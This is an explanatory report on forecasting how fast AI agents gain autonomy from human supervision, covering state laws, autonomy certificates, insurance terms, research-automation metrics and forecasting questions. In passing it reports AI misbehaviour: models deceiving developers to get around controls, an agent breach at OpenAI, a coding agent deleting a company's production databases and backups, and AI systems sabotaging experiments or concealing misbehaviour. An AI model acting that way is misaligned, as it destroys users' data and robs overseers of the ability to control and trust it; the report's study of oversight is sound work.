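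California's SB 53 also works through disclosure. A large developer must publish how it manages internal use of its models and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Those summaries are confidential under *SB 53*, so they can inform officials but not outside forecasters. The law doesn't require a company to report how long its agents run without human contact.

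SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers some harmful conduct by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, but only if the harm is very large, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The incidents that companies must report mostly involve injury, death or catastrophic harm. Companies must also report a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behavior. The Hugging Face breach started in a test and injured nobody, so SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report it.

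New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Audits may reveal more about internal agents than published frameworks do, if the auditors get access to the companies' records.

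SB 833, a California bill on AI in critical infrastructure, would have dealt with supervision more directly. Its author wanted to protect such systems by "putting a human in the loop", according to a California State Assembly analysis. A committee held the bill back on August 13, 2026, as CalMatters' *SB 833* shows.

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. That power would not cover how much freedom a customer gives an agent. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. If a federal law overrode the states' disclosure rules, the public could learn less about internal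 use than it does now.

### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

None of these laws sets out when a company may reduce supervision. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement on AI safety research by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a principle for this in its companion report on agents. Because people can't approve every action in a long task, the report recommends that they make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. If the agent then proves reliable, its developer can relax the approval requirements, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

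The principle isn't binding, and it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. A million harmless code edits by an agent are little evidence of how it would handle payments. Utah's prescription trial follows the same idea but specifies how many reviews must come first.

Claude Code's change of default fits the principle only partly. Anthropic gave the agent more freedom partly because it had evidence that automatic review worked, but also because it had evidence that human supervisors were performing badly, approving nearly everything.

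The European Commission's science and ethics advisers take a similar view of pace in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published on November 16, 2026. They recommend that low-risk uses move faster, while highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse ones need stronger testing and human oversight.

Certificates could make such rules easier to check. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a testing group like METR, certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that it behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. Other developers and agents could read the certificate, so a bank's system might refuse payment requests from any agent certified to act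 without approval.

A certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and working environment. A developer who added a tool that could alter a database would have to renew the certificate, though Feng and colleagues would allow a faster procedure for minor updates. Popular agents change so often that most renewals would have to use the faster procedure, and the outside body would need a reliable way to tell which updates are minor.

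User settings are a harder problem. Before August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default, but a quarter of interactive sessions started with all checks bypassed. A certificate based on the default settings would have misdescribed those sessions, while one covering every available setting would have put the product near the top of the scale. To get an accurate lower rating, Anthropic would have had to remove the bypass or limit it to certain customers.

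## Observations that would confirm or refute the forecasts

No law yet requires the certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, so forecasters have to judge agents' autonomy from evidence that companies, insurers and legislators produce for other reasons. Much of this evidence won't settle whether autonomy will come early or supervision will last. An indicator is useful if outsiders can see it, somebody measures it repeatedly in the same way, companies can't easily manipulate it, and the two sides predict different values for it.

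METR's time horizons pass the first two tests but mostly fail the last, because both groups can expect capabilities to keep growing. The number of actions that people approve fails the third test, because a company can raise it by adding approval prompts for trivial actions.

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views on AI risk. They estimated each question's "value of information", roughly how much the answer would help a forecaster. If a forecaster thinks early autonomy is 60% likely, a question that would move her to 59% or 61% is hardly worth asking, but one that would move her to 33% or 70% is worth asking.

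### What insurers will pay for

Insurance is a promising source of evidence because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many losses from AI because they didn't mention it. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) compares this with the early years of hacking, when insurers paid for losses they had never priced. They responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

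The same thing is now happening with AI. In January 2026, ISO, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. Its definition of generative AI, given in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, includes any trained system that can create content or responses, including code. The exclusion applies whether or not a person approved the system's actions, so its spread would show that insurers are nervous about AI, but not how much they value supervision. Its spread is also hard to track. Carrier Management (2026) reports that even one of the people who wrote the exclusions didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

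Cyber insurers have been less restrictive. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* reported in August 2026 that they were mostly clarifying their wording, though some executives were discussing exclusions, including for an agent that works as designed but makes a costly decision. That case matters most for autonomy because the loss involves no hacker or malfunction. Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script*, written after the OpenAI breach, says it is far from clear whether existing cyber policies cover losses from an agent's autonomous activity.

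Insurers already sell separate policies for AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million and yearly premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that the insurer Cowbell will start selling a policy on January 1, 2027, for businesses that use agents. The policy can pay when an agent exceeds its authorized scope, "acts without required approval" or produces inaccurate output, and it can cover misdirected payments and runaway computing bills. The approval condition applies only if the agent's owner required approval, so a company that lets its agents run freely would have to rely on one of the other conditions.

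Insurers also differ on which kind of supervision they reward. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan report that professional liability underwriters have begun asking firms for evidence of human-in-the-loop protocols, and that how firms govern AI will increasingly affect their premiums. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the startup Harbor plans to watch every agent a company runs, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. That would reward automatic review. AIUC, another startup, audits agents and charges less for safer ones, according to Fortune (2025).

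The most informative figures would be the prices of insuring the same agent with and without human approval. Suppose an insurer charges $30,000 a year if a person approves each action and $90,000 if nobody does. A full-time reviewer at $100 an hour costs about $200,000 a year, so the company would save $140,000 by paying the higher premium and dropping the reviewer. If the premium without approval were $300,000, the company would save money by keeping the reviewer. Early prices may be poor estimates, though, because insurers have little loss data. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a Gallagher survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered AI-linked losses, but that figure isn't the share of clients with losses.

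Sellers can take on the risk, as IDx did with its eye test. When an agent causes harm, the customer may blame the developer, who may answer that the customer set the agent up badly. A contract that makes the seller pay for mistakes the agent makes unsupervised settles part of that dispute in advance. It is also much harder to fake than an advertisement, unless it caps damages at a trivial sum.

### Measuring who does AI research

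Insurance will provide little evidence about agents inside AI companies, because these companies can bear their own losses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for them, based on experiments, staff surveys, daily operations and company records. Several are meant to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much it gets.

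The most direct measure of how much autonomy companies allow AI systems is a list of the actions the systems may take, such as changing live code or starting a training run, and the human review each action needs. Companies already have to make these decisions, so writing them down would take fairly little work. The list could still be misleading if managers grant exceptions freely or approve requests without checking them. Chan and colleagues therefore also want companies to record defects in AI-generated work by how closely people reviewed it.

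Comparing those defect rates can be misleading if a company sends only its riskiest changes to reviewers. Serious defects might then turn up in 3% of reviewed changes and only 2% of unreviewed ones, even if review helps. The company could find out whether it helps by choosing at random which of its routine changes to review.

A third measure is the number of detected incidents in which AI systems try to sabotage experiments, plant hidden flaws or conceal misbehavior. Better detection can raise this number even as the behavior becomes rarer. If a company detects half of 40 attempts one year and 90% of 30 attempts the next, the number rises from 20 to 27.

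The most relevant proposal for the third threshold is to survey staff after each major decision, such as launching a training run or releasing a model. Staff would report whether AI suggested the options, supplied the analysis or made recommendations that people adopted with little change. Chan and colleagues warn that staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and that companies would regard the answers as highly sensitive.

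Many of the 14 measures also record automation only after it has happened, and outsiders would struggle to check them. A company that feared government intervention could understate how much it had automated. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organizations help collect the data, and that companies report some of it to governments in confidence, possibly for publication as industry totals. Totals would help forecasters follow the trend, but they could hide one company that had automated much more than the rest.

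### Questions that forecasters have already asked

The permission list inspired the question *Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed >$1M training run* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. The market probability was 31% in May 2026, though hardly anyone had bet. The automated system that wrote the question from the paper by Chan and colleagues estimated 28%.

The answer is yes only if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind officially states by the end of 2027 that an agent started and managed a training run without approval for individual steps. The agent must choose at least one important setting and be able to change settings during the run without a person reviewing them first. A person may authorize the project at the start, but the answer is no if the agent needs permission to resume after a failure.

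These criteria are unusually detailed but inconsistent about cost. The title and summary set it at more than $1 million, while the detailed criteria require more than $10 million for a single run, so two judges could disagree about a $5 million run. The question would also resolve as no if a company gave an agent this authority without disclosing it. A yes would fit the second threshold better than the third, because people could still choose the project and set its budget.

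The Metaculus question *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?* asks whether one of the three chief executives will publicly commit to "specific limitations" on the autonomy of their company's AI. The forecast was 15% in September 2025, 22% in October and 10% at the end of July 2026, when 96 people had taken part.

The fall to 10% probably reflects the shorter time remaining rather than growing pessimism. If the chance of a pledge is the same every month, 22% with 14½ months left shrinks to about 8% with five months left. The July figure also dates from ten days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face breach, so the breach seems to have changed the forecast very little. The wording is also loose. In February, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon kept people responsible for the use of force, and judges could disagree about whether that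 is a specific limitation.

Other questions are even less precise. Manifold's *Will people regularly trust AI systems to "know best"* gave a 34% chance by January 2027 and 80% by January 2030, but its author planned to resolve it mostly on "vibes". Metaculus' *What percent of U.S. remote workers will delegate complex (>1hr independent tasks)* (2024) had a median forecast that 84% of these workers would hand such tasks to AI at least three times a week in 2030. Only 20 people took part, and a worker who checked every step would count the same as one who checked nothing.

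### Nine indicators

The cut-off values and dates in this table are judgements, not figures from any source. A value between the two cut-offs favors neither view. "Large developers" means Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Threshold | Indicator | Latest value | Favors early autonomy | Favors lasting supervision | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Default permission settings | Automatic review in Claude Code's terminal and VS Code sessions (December 2026) | Three large developers' office agents send outside e-mail unapproved by default by the end of 2027 | At most one does at the end of 2028 | Users change defaults |
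| First | Share of sessions without human approval | 20% for new and over 40% for experienced Claude Code users (early 2026, before the default changed) | Over 50% outside programming by the end of 2027 | Under 20% outside programming at the end of 2028 | Treats automatic review and no review alike |
| First | Production changes without human review | Allowed by 32% of companies with autonomous agents (August 2026) | 50% by the end of 2027 | Under 25% at the end of 2028 | Different companies answer each survey |
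| First | Rollbacks after incidents | OpenAI cut agents' access and paused some training for two weeks, but announced no return to per-action approval (July–August 2026) | No large developer restores per-action approval for 90 days by the end of 2027, despite a serious incident | Two do by the end of 2027 | Companies may hide incidents or give another reason |
| Second | Interventions per long task | At least one in over half of OpenAI's successful 4–8 hour tasks (September 2026) | At least one in under 20% by the end of 2027 | Still over 40% at the end of 2028 | Falls if people stop watching |
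| Second | Insurers' terms for agents' losses | Optional exclusions (January 2026); Cowbell's policy starts in January 2027 | Three large insurers charge at most 25% more without human approval by the end of 2028 | Most insurers exclude unapproved actions at the end of 2028 | Low limits make cover look generous |
| Second | Contracts accepting liability for unsupervised work | No public count; Doctronic's terms cap damages (October 2026) | Two large developers accept $1 million per claim in standard terms by the end of 2028 | None does at the end of 2029 | Big customers negotiate secret terms |
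| Third | Legal authority to act without sign-off | Barely begun, if at all, in Utah's prescription trial (September 2026) | Five US states allow it in a licensed profession by the end of 2028 | Utah still requires review, or has ended the trial, at the end of 2028 | Legal permission can come years before common use |
| Third | Authority over computing | No acknowledged case of an agent running a $10 million training run alone (April 2026) | Two developers let agents choose and fund such runs by the end of 2028 | Published permission lists still require sign-off at the end of 2029 | Companies may keep it secret |

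The first two rows cover work outside programming because further growth of automatic review within programming would fit both views. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* already lists automatic review as the starting mode, and the company's staff told Willison in July that almost everyone inside Anthropic uses it.

The legal row covers only part of the third threshold. A system that renews prescriptions has legal authority over a narrow decision, but it doesn't choose its own goals.

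Some indicators are more informative together. If people intervene less often while defects stay level, the agents probably need less help. If people intervene less often and also find fewer defects, they may have stopped checking.

### One question for each threshold

A precise question for the first threshold could be about e-mail, because nearly every office uses it and a sent message is hard to take back.

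On January 15, 2028, will agents from at least three of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI send e-mail to people outside a customer's organization without anyone approving each message, on the default settings of a new paid business account?

A judge opens an account with each company, connects a mailbox and changes no other settings. She gives the agent the addresses of five outside people and asks it to arrange a meeting with them. A company counts if at least one of its agents sends four or more of the five invitations without asking anyone to approve them, and if the judge can watch and stop that agent. Automatic review is allowed.

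The question for the second threshold has to exclude agents that spend most of their time waiting.

> Between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2028, will one organization complete at least 100 assignments in which an agent worked toward a goal for 72 hours or more without human direction?

Each assignment must include at least 24 hours of work, excluding time spent waiting for messages, events or other programs. Nobody may approve, correct or redirect the agent's work before it finishes, except to answer one question from the agent. The organization must use at least 50 of the results within 30 days. An outside auditor must inspect the logs and publish these counts by March 31, 2029; otherwise the answer is no.

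The third question is about money, because organizations already keep audited records of it.

> By December 31, 2030, will an AI system have spent at least $10 million of one organization's money within 12 months, with authority to decide what the money was for?

The system must spend at least $1 million in each of three budget categories, such as computing, equipment and outside contractors. No person may approve individual payments, and people may cancel or reverse fewer than 1% of them. Audited accounts, a securities filing or a court record must establish all of this by June 30, 2031. Requiring three categories excludes stock-trading and advertising programs, which handle large sums but can't decide to spend the money on something else.

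This question can miss a real transfer of control. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a programmer who gives Claude a high-level goal and accepts whatever it suggests unless the suggestion is obviously insane. A finance director could sign payments in the same way, and the question would resolve as no even though she had stopped making the decisions. Counting payments she signed without reading would fix that, but judges would then have to agree on what she had read.

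A forecasting question's wording can't anticipate every outcome. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) suggests a "resolution council" to judge questions that have no clear source for the answer. An easy precaution is to give two judges ten invented cases before a question opens and rewrite the question if they disagree on any of them.

### How far a rollback should move a forecast

Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster updates by multiplying her prior odds by the probability of the observation if one view is right, divided by its probability if the other is right. Suppose she thinks the second model question is 60% likely to resolve as yes, or odds of 3 to 2. Then, in 2027, an agent causes a serious incident, and its developer restores per-action approval as the default for at least 90 days.

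She might judge that such a rollback had a 15% chance if the question is going to resolve as yes, and a 45% chance if it isn't. The first figure isn't close to zero because a company can tighten its public product while its own research agents keep working for days. Her new odds are:

(3 ÷ 2) × (0.15 ÷ 0.45) = 1 ÷ 2

Odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of about 33%, down from 60%. If a serious incident happened and no rollback followed, she would use the remaining probabilities:

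(3 ÷ 2) × (0.85 ÷ 0.55) ≈ 2.3

That is about 70%. All these inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If she thought a rollback had a 30% chance under the early view instead of 15%, seeing one would lower her forecast only to 50%.

OpenAI's two-week pause in July 2026 should change the forecast much less, because a company that wanted to give its agents more freedom would still have had to repair its systems after a breach. If the pause had a 60% chance under the early view and a 70% chance under the other, a forecaster who gave the early view a 60% probability would lower it to about 56%.

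She also shouldn't count the same evidence twice. If a second developer restores approvals a week later, multiplying her odds by one third again would take her from 33% to about 14%. But if the second developer was probably copying the first, and would have done so under either view, its decision should barely change her estimate.

The absence of a rollback is informative only if something happened that might have caused one. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. The backups were also lost, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. Four months later, Anthropic still made automatic review the default in Claude Code. That is only mild evidence for the early view, because one small company's loss puts little pressure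 on a large developer. The evidence would be much stronger if an agent destroyed a bank's records and every developer kept its defaults that year.
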